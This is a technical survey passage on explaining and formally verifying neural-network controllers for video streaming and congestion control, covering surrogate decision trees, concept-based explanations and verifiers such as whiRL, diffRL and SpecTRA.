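A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the buffer holds less than eight seconds. Each answer leads to another question or to a decision, and the end points are called leaves. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, introduced Metis, a program that converts controllers such as Pensieve into trees:

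1. Metis runs the network on traces and records each state together with the network's choice.
2. It trains a tree to predict the choice from the state.
3. It runs the tree in the network's place. When the tree strays from the network's course, the network takes over, and Metis records its choices from there and retrains the tree.
4. It gives more weight to the states in which a wrong choice would cost most.
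5. It prunes branches that add little accuracy.

The correction in step 3 matters because small errors accumulate. A tree that picks a slightly higher bitrate than Pensieve may drain the buffer to a level it never reaches under Pensieve. The original recordings contain no examples at that level, so the tree's next choice is unreliable.

For the weighting, Metis samples each recorded state s with a probability proportional to

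V(s) − min Q(s, a)

A state's weight is V(s), the expected total future reward from that state, minus min Q(s, a), the expected total if the network first takes the worst available action. Suppose the expected reward for a player with a nearly empty buffer is 20 points, or −30 after the worst action. That state gets a weight of 50. If a player with a full buffer has an expected reward of 40 points, or 37 after the worst action, the weight is only 3. Meng and colleagues found that resampling states by these weights improved QoE on 73% of traces. The tree for Pensieve had up to 1,000 leaves before pruning. When pruned to 200, it scored within 0.6% of the network.

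The first two layers of Pensieve's tree test the bitrate of the previous chunk, whereas hand-written rules usually start from the buffer or the predicted speed. Meng and colleagues used this finding to redesign the network. They connected the previous bitrate directly to the output layer and retrained the network, and average QoE on the test traces rose by 5.1%.

They also noticed that Pensieve hardly ever chose two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kbps. On a steady 3,000 kbps link, the best policy is to stay at 2,850, and three heuristics, including RobustMPC, did so. Pensieve chose 2,850 for only 0.4% of chunks and otherwise moved between 1,850 and 4,300. The linear QoE score subtracts 4.9 points for the quality changes in each move up and back, more than it subtracts for a one-second stall.

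This fault can be found without a tree by counting the network's choices, and an earlier workshop paper had reported the same imbalance. But the tree made the fault easier to repair. Meng and colleagues oversampled the neglected bitrates until each made up about 1% of the training examples, and the new tree scored about 1% higher than Pensieve on average. Repairing the network itself would have meant changing its reward and retraining it for hours or days, with no guarantee of success.

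Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, added checks to this approach. Their program, Trustee, takes a trained model and its training data and produces a tree and a "trust report". The report helps engineers look for shortcuts, spurious correlations and weakness on inputs unlike the training data. For example, if the first split in a tree for Pensieve were on the number of chunks left, the network might have memorized something about the training video instead of learning to respond to the connection. Trustee's documentation includes an application to Pensieve and a comparison with Metis.

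Size is the main obstacle to using such trees. When Patel and colleagues ran Trustee on Gelato, the full tree had 195 decision nodes and a depth of 13, and the pruned tree still had 61 nodes and a depth of 10. The path to the puzzling low bitrate has seven tests of the buffer, the sizes of chosen chunks and the quality of upcoming ones, at various points in time. An operator can follow every test and still not know why the network chose that bitrate.

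People can misinterpret even a smaller tree. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined a tree with 31 leaves from PiTree, another conversion program. It did well on American broadband traces but worse than BBA on a 5G data set with an average speed of 347 Mbps, apparently because it was slow to move to high bitrates. They removed a question from one branch so that the branch always led to the top bitrate. The score on the 5G data fell from 3.81 to 3.77 instead of rising. The broadband score also fell, from 0.88 to 0.87, though that change is tiny compared with the variation in the scores. These specialists misjudged the effect of a single edit, although Meng and colleagues had expected people to spot an erroneous interpretation easily because the trees are concise.

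Jia and colleagues responded with ComTree, which searches for trees that are easier to understand. It first generates every tree whose score is within a set margin of the best, where the score is the tree's errors plus a penalty for each leaf. Two language models then compare the trees in pairs, and ComTree discards a tree only when both models rate it harder to understand. The resulting trees perform better than PiTree's and have about a fifth as many nodes. It is less certain that developers find them easier to understand, because language models made the comparisons instead of developers, and repeated runs were only 60% consistent.

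### When the trees make the decisions

An explanation based on a surrogate describes the surrogate rather than the network in use. An operator can avoid this problem by deploying the surrogate in place of the network. Other work also aims to deploy readable controllers, but has language models write the rules directly. Replacing the network with a surrogate can also make pages load faster. Meng and colleagues calculated that, at 1,200 kbps, Pensieve's network adds 9.36 seconds to a web page's loading time, while the decision tree made from it adds 0.06 seconds.

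In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022), Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues replaced the neural network in their controller, RL-CC, with decision trees, mainly for speed. RL-CC runs on the network cards of computers in a data centre, where a round trip takes about 10 microseconds and the controller has about 2 to make a decision. The original kind of network, which has a recurrent layer, took 450 microseconds on the card even after they had shrunk it and simplified its arithmetic. A smaller network without the recurrent layer took 17, and decision trees trained to imitate that smaller network took 0.9.

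The trees' faster decisions made a large difference when many flows shared the link. In a test on seven cards with 128 flows to one receiver, the trees delivered 85% of the link's capacity and lost about 7 packets per flow, while the smaller neural network delivered 39% and lost about 16,000. With only 16 flows, the network did slightly better, at 91% against 86%. In a simulation that gave both the same decision time, their results were almost identical, so the trees' advantage came from speed rather than a better policy.

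RL-CC's trees are less readable than a single decision tree. A tree small enough for the card's memory did not perform well, so Fuhrer and colleagues used up to ten, each at most four questions deep, whose outputs the card adds together. No single path gives the reason for a decision. To study the policy, they fed it nine combinations of past and present conditions and recorded the factor by which it multiplied the sending rate:

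| Previous condition | Link now under-used | Link now on target | Link now congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-used | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| On target | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Congested | 1.15 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

When an under-used link reaches its target, the controller cuts its rate by 8% instead of holding steady. Fuhrer and colleagues suggest that it has learned to allow for other senders speeding up at the same time. The controller cuts its rate by 10% or 11% when congestion begins, but by only 6% when congestion persists. DCQCN, a common data-centre heuristic, cuts more and more sharply as congestion continues.

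These outputs appear to come from the neural network, not from the trees that imitate it, and the behaviour between the nine points tested is unknown. But the card runs the trees, so an engineer can repeat the test on them and follow each calculation to the end.

### What would follow from another choice

An operator who disagrees with a low bitrate may care less about which inputs led to it than about what a medium one would have done. CrystalBox, which Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, introduced, predicts the future reward for each choice and splits it into the parts of the QoE score:

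Q(s, a) = Q_quality(s, a) + Q_stalls(s, a) + Q_changes(s, a)

Each term is the expected total of one part of the reward if the controller takes action a in state s and then chooses actions as usual, with later chunks counting slightly less. To learn these totals, CrystalBox replays training traces with the finished controller and records what follows. Some replays begin with an action the controller would not have chosen, so the data also cover alternatives. CrystalBox then trains a second network to predict the totals, without changing the controller.

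For Gelato's puzzling decision, the output might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Choice | Quality | Stalls | Quality changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bitrate | 30 | −1 | −2 | 27 |
| Medium bitrate | 36 | −10 | −2 | 24 |

The operator could see at once that the risk of stalling outweighs the better picture. If the medium bitrate had the higher total, either the controller's choice or the prediction would probably be wrong, and the case would be worth investigating.

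Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox on Maguro, the controller that led on Puffer but later stalled heavily in São Paulo. They compared two states with very similar histories, where Maguro chose a medium bitrate in one and a high bitrate in the other. LIME, a widely used method that ranks inputs by their influence on one decision, listed recent transmission times, chunk sizes and buffer levels for both bitrates in both states, which didn't explain why the choices differed. CrystalBox predicted that a high bitrate would cause stalls in one state but not the other.

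The split can also help engineers set the reward. In another example, a controller lowered the bitrate even when conditions seemed good. With a stall penalty of 100, predicted stalling was the main reason for most of these drops. With penalties of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the bitrate less often, and predicted stalling was less often the main reason.

CrystalBox predicts the consequences of a controller's choice but does not trace the calculation behind it, so a controller could make a good choice for a bad reason and CrystalBox's explanation would look the same. Its predictions also depend on the replayed traces. If those traces resemble the controller's training data, CrystalBox and the controller may make the same mistake on an unfamiliar connection, and CrystalBox may predict few stalls where viewers have many.

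### Explanations in an operator's own terms

Agua expresses a decision in terms of concepts such as "volatile network throughput" or "rapidly depleting buffer", each of which may involve many inputs over several chunks. Patel and colleagues build the surrogate in five steps:

1. A language model reads a survey of the field and proposes concepts. A program removes near-duplicates, and an operator edits the list. The list for video has 16 concepts, and the one for congestion control has 8.
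2. For each recorded input, the language model fills in a template that describes the trends. In one example, the throughput reading was at the top of its scale for ten chunks and the buffer was full, and the model described a stable network and a robust buffer.
3. A text-embedding model turns descriptions and concepts into lists of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar they are. A similarity below 0.2 counts as low, from 0.2 to 0.6 as medium, and above 0.6 as high.
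4. A small network learns to predict these levels from the controller's embedding, the numbers that the controller's own early layers compute from an input.
5. A linear formula learns to reproduce the controller's decision from the predicted levels.

The whole surrogate is

f′(x) = Wᵀδ(h(x)) + b

Here h(x) is the controller's embedding of input x, δ gives the probability of each level for each concept, W holds the weights and b holds a constant for each possible decision. For video, δ produces 48 probabilities, three for each of 16 concepts. If the high level of "extreme network degradation" has a probability of 0.8 and a weight of 3 for the low bitrate, it adds 2.4 to that bitrate's score. The language model helps only with training, so its mistakes do not directly affect individual explanations.

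For the puzzling decision, Agua gives "extreme network degradation" as the main reason, with a small share for "recent network improvement". Patel and colleagues found both in the inputs, where transmission times had tripled and then partly recovered. They also found that a medium bitrate would have been favoured if "moderate network throughput" and "avoiding large quality fluctuations" had been stronger and "high network throughput" had been absent. They conclude that Gelato gives more weight to throughput than to the buffer, and that throughput had not recovered enough.

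A concept that counted against the decision still gets a small positive bar in such an explanation, because Agua converts the contributions into positive shares with an exponential formula. Contributions of 2.4, 0 and −1, for example, become 89%, 8% and 3%. The operator therefore cannot tell from the small share for "recent network improvement" whether the improvement favoured the low bitrate or opposed it.

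Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate's decision matches the original model's. Patel and colleagues measured it for Gelato, for a version of Aurora, and for LUCID, a network that detects denial-of-service attacks:

| Original model | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned tree | Agua with Llama 3.3 | Agua with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato | 94.6% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
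| Aurora | 21.5% | 23.5% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| LUCID | 99.1% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

Trustee's tree matched only about one in five of Aurora's decisions, so its explanations of Aurora are worth little. Agua has an advantage in this comparison because it starts from the controller's embedding, where part of the controller's processing is already done, while the tree has only the raw inputs. The 48 probabilities may also carry useful information unrelated to the concepts' names. Training a copy of Agua's model on shuffled concept labels would show how much of its fidelity depends on what the labels mean.

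Agua helped its designers, Patel and colleagues, find a problem in Aurora, whose throughput swung widely on a seemingly stable link. Agua's explanations repeatedly gave "rapidly increasing latency" as the reason for Aurora's cuts in sending rate. The designers inferred that Aurora had too little information about latency. They added average latency to its inputs, lengthened its history from 10 intervals to 15, lowered the learning rate and encouraged more exploration in training. The new version held steady near the link's capacity. Because they made all four changes at once, however, the result doesn't establish whether the diagnosis was right. Retraining Aurora with only the two changes to the training settings would have provided a useful comparison.

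Agua can also describe distribution shift. Patel and colleagues labelled each of Gelato's 2021 training traces, and each Puffer trace from June 2024, with its three main concepts. Volatile throughput, rapidly depleting buffers and recent improvements were more common in the 2024 traces, while stable buffers and extreme degradation were rarer. A plot of throughput alone had shown that conditions had changed, but not how.

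They then retrained Gelato only on the new traces whose concepts had been scarce in 2021. This version reached a higher QoE than one retrained on all the new traces, even though the latter trained for more than 10 million steps. Memento's results on Puffer, where a predictor improved by keeping rare samples, suggest that selecting unusual traces may help regardless of the method used. The experiment did not compare concepts with a simpler measure of rarity.

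### Whether the list of concepts is complete

Agua can give only reasons that are on its list. If Gelato reacts to something that none of the 16 concepts describes, the linear formula will attribute the decision to whichever concepts tend to occur with it. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, object that Agua offers no way to verify that its list is complete, and propose a measure:

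completeness = variance covered by the concepts / total variance

Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. Completeness is the share of those numbers' variance, across many inputs, that lies along the concepts' directions. If a model had only two internal numbers, with variances of 9 and 1, a single concept aligned with the first would give a completeness of 90%.

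Using Agua's lists, they found a completeness of 13.3% for video, 8.7% for congestion control and 12.7% for attack detection. These figures are low, but the spaces have 3,096 dimensions, and 16 random directions would cover only about 0.5% of evenly spread variation. The figures may describe the text embeddings that Agua uses for labelling rather than the controller's internal numbers, because the original Aurora's hidden layers have only 32 and 16 units, far fewer than 3,096.

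Because large spaces contain much noise, Niedermayer and colleagues added a second measure. They kept only the directions with the most variance and calculated how large a share of the total variance those directions could hold while the concepts still covered almost all of that share. This was about 76% for congestion control, which they call substantial, and about 58% to 64% for the other two, which they call moderate.

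This measure gives eight concepts full coverage of the eight strongest directions almost automatically, because eight vectors that point in unrelated directions always cover a space of eight dimensions or fewer, whatever they mean. Eight random vectors would do as well. A high score may show only that a few directions hold most of the variance. Niedermayer and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature can vary little and still be critical to a decision, in which case either measure could miss it. They have identified a real gap in Agua's explanations, but their figures do not establish how large it is.

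### What high fidelity can hide

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 decisions, 100 of them made with an almost empty buffer on a failing connection. A surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the controller on 500 decisions, which could include all 100 of those. Agua's 98.3% fidelity for Gelato would still allow 170 disagreements. Such errors are most dangerous in decisions that risk a stall, because these decisions are rare and matter most.

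Fidelity can also look high because the controller is easy to imitate. If a controller picks the top bitrate in 90% of test states, a surrogate that always answers "top bitrate" has 90% fidelity. Patel and colleagues checked for this and found that Agua did hardly better than such a constant answer with very few concepts, but much better with more. An operator could learn more from separate figures for dangerous states, such as those with under four seconds of video in the buffer, or from a score that weights each error by how much it harms performance, as Metis does when it selects training examples.

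A surrogate may also match the controller's decision for the wrong reason. Trustee's tree and Agua both imitate Gelato well on average, yet they explain the low bitrate differently. The tree's path depends on the buffer, chunk sizes and upcoming quality, while Agua's explanation is a slow network. These conditions tend to occur together on ordinary traces, so a fidelity test may not distinguish the two explanations. But the buffer can also be empty on a good connection, for example after a viewer skips ahead in a recorded video. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that Agua cannot provide exact guarantees, and that its explanation may not reflect the model's reasoning when the model could reach the same decision in several ways.

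An operator can test a proposed cause by changing the controller's inputs. For the puzzling decision, the operator would replace the two- and three-second transmission times with one-second ones, leave the other inputs alone, and run Gelato again. If it still picks the low bitrate, slow transmission cannot be the whole reason. The altered input may be unrealistic, because fast downloads would normally have left a fuller buffer. Replaying the whole session on a faster connection would therefore be a useful second test.

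### Whether explanations lead to better decisions

Jacobs and colleagues define trust in a model as being comfortable handing control to it. An explanation can produce that comfort without giving good grounds for it. *How do I fool you?* (2019) reports an experiment in which participants said whether they trusted a model for bail decisions enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the actual model, which used race and gender, said yes. Misleading explanations of the same model led other participants to trust it. The answers seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

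Network control carries a similar risk, because a tree that happened to omit a controller's reliance on a spurious input would make the controller look safer than it is. Bail decisions are a different task, though, and network engineers can run tests that those participants could not.

The evidence for Metis, CrystalBox and Agua is mostly fidelity or performance measurements and examples that their designers worked through. Patel, Han and colleagues noted in a paper that preceded Agua, *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* (2024), that fidelity does not measure how useful an explanation is in practice. For Agua, they compared the language model's descriptions with human ones on 16 inputs, and the two shared a little over 72% of their top five concepts. That comparison tests the labels but not the decisions people make with them. To test usefulness more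 directly, researchers could give operators several controllers, some with planted faults, show explanations to half of the operators, and count how many faulty controllers each group approved.

### Why an explanation sets no limit

A correct explanation of why Gelato chose a low bitrate covers only that decision. Gelato might still request the highest bitrate in a slightly different state with a nearly empty buffer. Averaging explanations over thousands of states does not rule this out, because the average can hide a single bad choice.

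A program can check a tree's behaviour completely. With 200 leaves, it can list the inputs that lead to each leaf and confirm that no leaf requests 4,300 kbps when the buffer is nearly empty and downloads are slow. The result applies to every request the player makes if the player runs the tree, but if the tree is only a surrogate for the neural network, the result does not cover states in which the two decide differently.

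## Proving or refuting properties of a trained controller

A verifier is a program that analyses the neural network's own weights, so its results apply to that network rather than to a simpler imitation of it. Verifiers have proved some properties of versions of Aurora and Pensieve and refuted others. But each result depends on the range of inputs the engineer chose and on how much of the network path the verifier models, so a proved property may hold in fewer conditions than its wording suggests.

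### A query and its two answers

A verification query consists of a neural network N, a condition P on its input x, and a condition Q on its output. Q is the negation of the requirement, so it describes the behaviour the engineer wants to rule out. The verifier has to decide whether any x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). If no such x exists, the requirement holds for every input that P allows. Otherwise, the verifier returns such an x as a counterexample.

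Suppose the requirement is that Pensieve never requests 4,300 kbps when its buffer is nearly empty and the connection is slow. P would limit the buffer input to under four seconds and the eight throughput inputs to under 1 Mbps, and allow the other inputs any normal value. Q would be the condition that 4,300 kbps has the highest score of the six bitrates.

Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate a refutation with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. Its hidden units apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The requirement is that the output is always positive, so P allows every input and Q is "the output is zero or less". The input (1, 1) is a counterexample:

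1. The first hidden layer computes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and −5 + 1 + 2 = −2, which ReLU turns into 4 and 0.
2. The second hidden layer turns these into 0 and 9.
3. The output layer multiplies the 9 by −2, which gives −18.

An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network once. A proof is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs.

### Proof by cases

Instead of trying inputs one by one, a verifier can calculate limits on what each unit can output. Take a network with one input x, between −2 and 2, and the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The requirement is that the output is never negative. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so these limits show only that the output is at least −1. The verifier can then split the range in two:

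- If x is below 1, the second unit is zero and the output is ReLU(x), which is never negative.
- If x is 1 or more, both units pass their values on and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1.

These two cases prove the requirement for every x in the range.

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit either outputs zero or passes its value on. Once a verifier fixes which of the two each unit does, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. A network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ such cases, or about 280 trillion for Aurora's 48 units. Tight bounds on the units' values let a verifier rule out most cases without checking them, but in the worst case the number left to check still grows exponentially with n.

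Modern verifiers combine both techniques. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that first place went to α,β-CROWN, which uses graphics processors to calculate the limits and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into cases. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, because a verifier that sometimes "proves" false properties is worse than no verifier.

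### Several decisions in a row

A single chunk at the lowest bitrate hardly matters to a viewer, but a whole video at that bitrate does, so some properties must be checked over a sequence of decisions. To check k decisions in a row, Eliyahu and colleagues' program, whiRL, places k copies of the neural network side by side, adds conditions that link them, and gives them to the verifier as one large network. For example, Aurora's input is a history of ten intervals, so the second copy's input must be the first copy's history shifted by one interval, with one new set of measurements at the end.

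With k copies of the network, the number of hidden units grows from n to kn, and the maximum number of cases grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ. For two copies of Aurora, the maximum is about 8 × 10²⁸.

Network controllers suit the method better than most neural networks do, partly because many are small. Eliyahu and colleagues list 48 hidden units for Aurora and 384 for Pensieve, and several other controllers have fewer than 100. Their inputs are statistics chosen by engineers, such as loss and delay, so an engineer can write "no packet loss" as a condition on ten numbers, which is much easier than describing a pedestrian as a condition on pixels. The input histories also overlap, so five copies of Aurora have only 42 free inputs out of 150.

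The conditions that link the copies must also describe how the environment can respond to each decision. Where an exact description would be too complex, Eliyahu and colleagues deliberately used a looser one that also allows some impossible responses. For Aurora, they constrained how the history shifts from one step to the next but did not model a queue or a link's capacity. A proof is still valid because it covers every real response, but a counterexample may rely on a sequence of measurements that no real link could produce.

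### What whiRL found in 2021

Eliyahu and colleagues checked four properties of Aurora and two of Pensieve. For Aurora, they defined an "excellent link" as one where delay stayed within 1% of its lowest recorded value and hardly changed, and every packet arrived. They defined "heavy loss" as the same low delay with at least twice as many packets sent as acknowledged, which can happen on a link with a very short queue.

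| Controller | Conditions | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent link | Eventually changes its rate | No violation found up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | Excellent link | Eventually raises its rate | Refuted at k = 2 |
| Aurora | Heavy loss | Lowers its rate at once | Refuted at k = 1 |
| Aurora | Heavy loss | Eventually lowers its rate | No violation up to k = 8, no answer for 9 or 10 |
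| Pensieve | Fast downloads, at least four seconds in the buffer | Eventually leaves the lowest bitrate | Refuted for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads, four seconds in the buffer | Eventually returns to the lowest bitrate | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |

The most serious result for Aurora is the refutation at k = 2. The counterexample is a cycle of two inputs that both indicate an excellent link, yet Aurora lowers its rate in response to each. Because the same input always produces the same output, the cycle can repeat until the sender reaches its minimum rate and stays there, leaving the user with a very slow download on an empty link.

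The failure under heavy loss is milder. Aurora held its rate steady when it should have cut it, but whiRL found no cycle of up to eight decisions in which Aurora never cut its rate. The first property in the table is very weak, since it rules out only an output of exactly zero. An output of 0.001 would satisfy it but raise the rate by only 0.0025%.

For Pensieve, each counterexample is a complete short video, lasting from 12 seconds at k = 2 to 36 seconds at k = 8. Pensieve chooses the lowest bitrate for every chunk after the first, although the downloads are fast enough for a higher one. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that, because its reward penalizes stalls heavily, Pensieve learned to lower the bitrate on bad connections but not to raise it on good ones.

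They also ran the checks at intermediate stages of training. For both controllers, the properties that held at the end already held early in training. Aurora's other properties failed at every stage, so training it for longer would probably not have made them hold.

For the fourth Aurora property, the verifier took seconds with up to three copies, minutes with four to six, and hours with seven or eight. With nine copies, it had not produced an answer after 24 hours.

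Eliyahu and colleagues advise interpreting the negative results cautiously. Their verifier could not handle the smooth activation function in Aurora's hidden units, so they replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network, which then earned a similar reward. They also trained their own version of Pensieve, which always takes the highest-scoring bitrate. Some of the systems they studied include ordinary code that overrides the neural network in dangerous situations, but the checks did not include this code. The findings therefore show that networks much like Aurora and Pensieve can have these faults, but not that every trained copy has them.

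### Proofs without a time limit

The whiRL results without a violation cover only a limited number of decisions, so a longer run could still contain a failure. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed this limit with k-induction. Their program, whiRL 2.0, looks for k bad states in a row that could begin anywhere, not only at the start of a session. If no such run exists, the bad behaviour can never last k steps or more, however long the connection stays open, because any longer run would contain one of length k.

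With this method, they proved that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss. The proof needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. They also proved that Aurora eventually raises its rate on an excellent link. That proof used k = 2 and took seconds.

The second proof appears to contradict the 2021 counterexample to the same requirement. Amir and colleagues describe their property as the earlier one but do not explain why the results differ. The two results cannot both be true of the same weights under the same conditions. A retrained network or a narrower definition of "excellent" would explain the discrepancy. An operator should therefore treat a certificate as applying only to the exact weights and ranges that were verified.

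This proof also doesn't guarantee that the sending rate rises over time. It rules out two decisions in a row without an increase, but Aurora could still alternate between outputs of −1 and +0.01. Each pair would lower the rate by about 2.4%, so on an empty link the rate could halve roughly every 57 intervals without violating the property. A more useful requirement would set a minimum increase over a fixed number of intervals.

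Amir and colleagues proved that Pensieve does not choose the highest bitrate on a poor connection, where the buffer holds four seconds of video and downloads take between 4 and 15 seconds. The proof used a single copy of the network and took about 20 minutes. They assumed that all eight recent downloads took the same time, and they checked times in steps of 0.1 seconds. The proof therefore does not cover connections whose download times vary, as they do on most poor connections.

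The same program can search for where a property begins to fail. Suppose an engineer wants to know how sharply Aurora could cut its rate on an excellent link. The verifier might prove that an output of −1 or lower is impossible, find an input that gives −0.5 or lower, and then try −0.75. Each result halves the remaining range. For Aurora, the search took a few seconds.

Amir and colleagues used this kind of search on several copies of Aurora that had the same training data and similar rewards. They looked for patterns of heavy loss that did not make a copy slow down. In some copies, the failures depended on how much the loss figures varied within the history, with the highest at least twice the lowest, and in others on the absolute size of the figures. The copies could behave very differently on an unfamiliar link, but an average score would not have distinguished them.

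### Comparing two runs of one network

The properties in the whiRL studies describe extreme conditions in which the right decision is obvious. They don't cover conditions such as a link with 5% extra delay and a little loss. An engineer may not know the best sending rate for that link but can still say how the rate should change if conditions improve. Zangooei and colleagues built a program called diffRL to check such requirements over wide ranges of inputs. It uses two copies of the same neural network, but they represent two versions of the same moment instead of two successive decisions.

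The first copy receives any input x in the stated range, and the second receives x + s, where s is a small change. The general property is

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every permitted x and s

Here π gives the controller's decision, f compares the two decisions and d is the largest acceptable difference. Robustness and monotonicity are special cases. For robustness, f is |π(x + s) − π(x)|. For the monotonicity rule that higher throughput must not lower the bitrate, f is the decrease π(x) − π(x + s), and s may only raise the throughput measurement.

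Verifiers cannot easily handle Pensieve's choice of the highest-scoring bitrate when the input can vary, so diffRL makes a separate query for each forbidden pair of choices. Zangooei and colleagues looked for drops of three or more levels, and Pensieve's six bitrates allow six such drops. For the drop from 4,300 to 300 kbps, the query checks whether any permitted input makes the first copy choose 4,300 and the second choose 300. The property holds only if none of the six queries finds such an input. Robustness needs twelve queries because the bitrate may jump in either direction.

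The rule allows Pensieve to drop two bitrate levels each time throughput rises slightly, so two small rises in a row could take it from 4,300 to 1,850 and then to 750 kbps without a violation.

BBA meets both monotonicity requirements that Zangooei and colleagues set for Pensieve. An engineer can confirm this without a verifier, because BBA ignores throughput and never lowers the bitrate as the buffer fills.

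### Results at partial and full coverage

Zangooei and colleagues allowed ten minutes for each query and varied how much of each input's normal range it covered. At 60% or 80% of each range, they settled most queries for Pensieve. At 100%, many more queries, especially those about robustness, ran out of time and returned "unknown". The verifiers still found some definite violations, including a few in the final versions of the network, where higher measured throughput led to a much lower bitrate.

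These percentages apply to each input separately. If all 25 inputs vary, 80% of each range covers only 0.4% of all combinations, and 60% covers about three in a million. The extremes of each range are also excluded. If the buffer input ranges from 4 to 60 seconds, the 80% setting covers 9.6 to 54.4 seconds, which leaves out every state in which the viewer is close to a stall. A result of "safe at 80%" is therefore little evidence of safety in the decisions that matter most.

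The results for Aurora depended heavily on whether the extremes of the input ranges were included. Zangooei and colleagues checked a version with a history of three intervals, and so nine inputs, against two monotonicity properties and one robustness property. The robustness property requires that a small change in the measurements not reverse Aurora's decision, from an expected output of at least 0.25 to one of −0.25 or less, or the other way round. Such a reversal would turn a 0.6% increase in the sending rate into a cut of about the same size. All three verifiers they tried proved that Aurora satisfied all three properties over 70% of each range, but it violated all three over the full ranges.

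Of the three verifiers, only Gurobi, a general-purpose optimization program, found those violations. α,β-CROWN and Marabou, the verifier behind whiRL, ran out of time. For the larger version of Pensieve, about 60% of the settled queries were settled by only one verifier. An operator who relies on one tool may take an "unknown" result to mean that the query can't be settled, when another tool could find a counterexample.

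Network size also affects whether a proof is possible. Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, one with about 103,000 weights and one with about 27,000. The two earned almost the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one had roughly 45% fewer queries with unknown results. An operator who wants proofs would have good reason to choose the smaller network if it also does as well on real traffic.

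Some violations were large. In a controller that allocates radio capacity among groups of mobile users, a change of 0.001 in the inputs raised the allocation from 3 units to 29, almost the maximum. The network was lightly loaded, when nobody would expect a sudden change.

Verifiers have improved quickly. *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023) wrote these requirements for Pensieve but checked only the radio controller. Each query took under a second when the controller had two hidden layers of 32 units, but could take hours with wider layers. Three years later, diffRL settled most queries at partial coverage for a network with 103,000 weights. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN now supports smooth activation functions and recurrent layers, which whiRL did not. A new version of the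 competition's standard format can describe several uses of the same network in one property.

Even when a verification tool supports a type of layer, a proof may not be feasible. A proof about Sage would have to cover every possible state of its large recurrent layer, as well as every set of measurements.

### Who writes the properties

A verifier checks whatever property it is given, so a badly chosen property leads to a worthless proof or a misleading alarm. The whiRL study by Eliyahu and colleagues, for example, defines low delay as within 1% of the minimum, and describes that definition as fairly ad hoc. *NN4SysBench*, by Lin, He and colleagues, presents a set of verification problems that includes versions of Aurora and Pensieve. It describes its own properties as subjective, many of them "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey", and regards the design of good properties as an open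 question.

Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, tried to derive properties from existing heuristics instead. If two trusted heuristics never make a certain choice in some situation, a neural network probably shouldn't make it either. For Pensieve, their program, SpecTRA, works as follows:

1. It records the decisions of a buffer-based rule and a planner on Pensieve's training traces.
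2. It divides the possible buffer levels and the last three download times into small cells.
3. It keeps the cells in which both heuristics appear often enough and neither ever chose at least one of the bitrates.
4. It groups neighbouring cells and draws a box around each group. Inside the box, the neural network may choose only bitrates that one of the heuristics chose there.

This took less than 30 seconds and produced 30 properties. One applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video, the last two downloads each took 2.8 to 6.6 seconds, and the one before them took 5.4 to 9.2 seconds. Under those conditions, Pensieve may request only 300 or 750 kbps. A person writing rules by hand would be unlikely to pick such limits, but an engineer can read the property and see that it makes sense.

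Chaudhary and colleagues then gave the 30 properties to α,β-CROWN for three sizes of Pensieve:

| Version of Pensieve | Proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium (the original design) | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 |

They also searched for extreme violations in the large version. In one, Pensieve requested the highest bitrate even though the buffer held a single chunk and the latest download had been slow. This risked stalling the video, and the buffer-based rule would have chosen the lowest bitrate.

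Most of the refutations are less alarming than the table suggests, because violations are rare under ordinary conditions. On recorded sessions, the three versions satisfied the properties in 96–99% of the decisions that the properties covered. The planner violated them in 13% of its covered decisions, even though SpecTRA derived them partly from its behaviour, so they can't be strict requirements. Chaudhary and colleagues present the properties as guidance and want neural networks to be free to outperform the heuristics. A property based on heuristics might rule out a plan like Pensieve's, which filled the buffer at the lowest bitrate before switching to high definition.

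SpecTRA's automatically generated properties apply to 59–96% of the two heuristics' recorded decisions, compared with 1–9% for whiRL's. But on the states that Pensieve itself reached, coverage was similar, at 13–31% for SpecTRA and 13–27% for whiRL. A neural controller brings the buffer to levels that the heuristics rarely reach, so the heuristics provide little evidence about how it should behave there.

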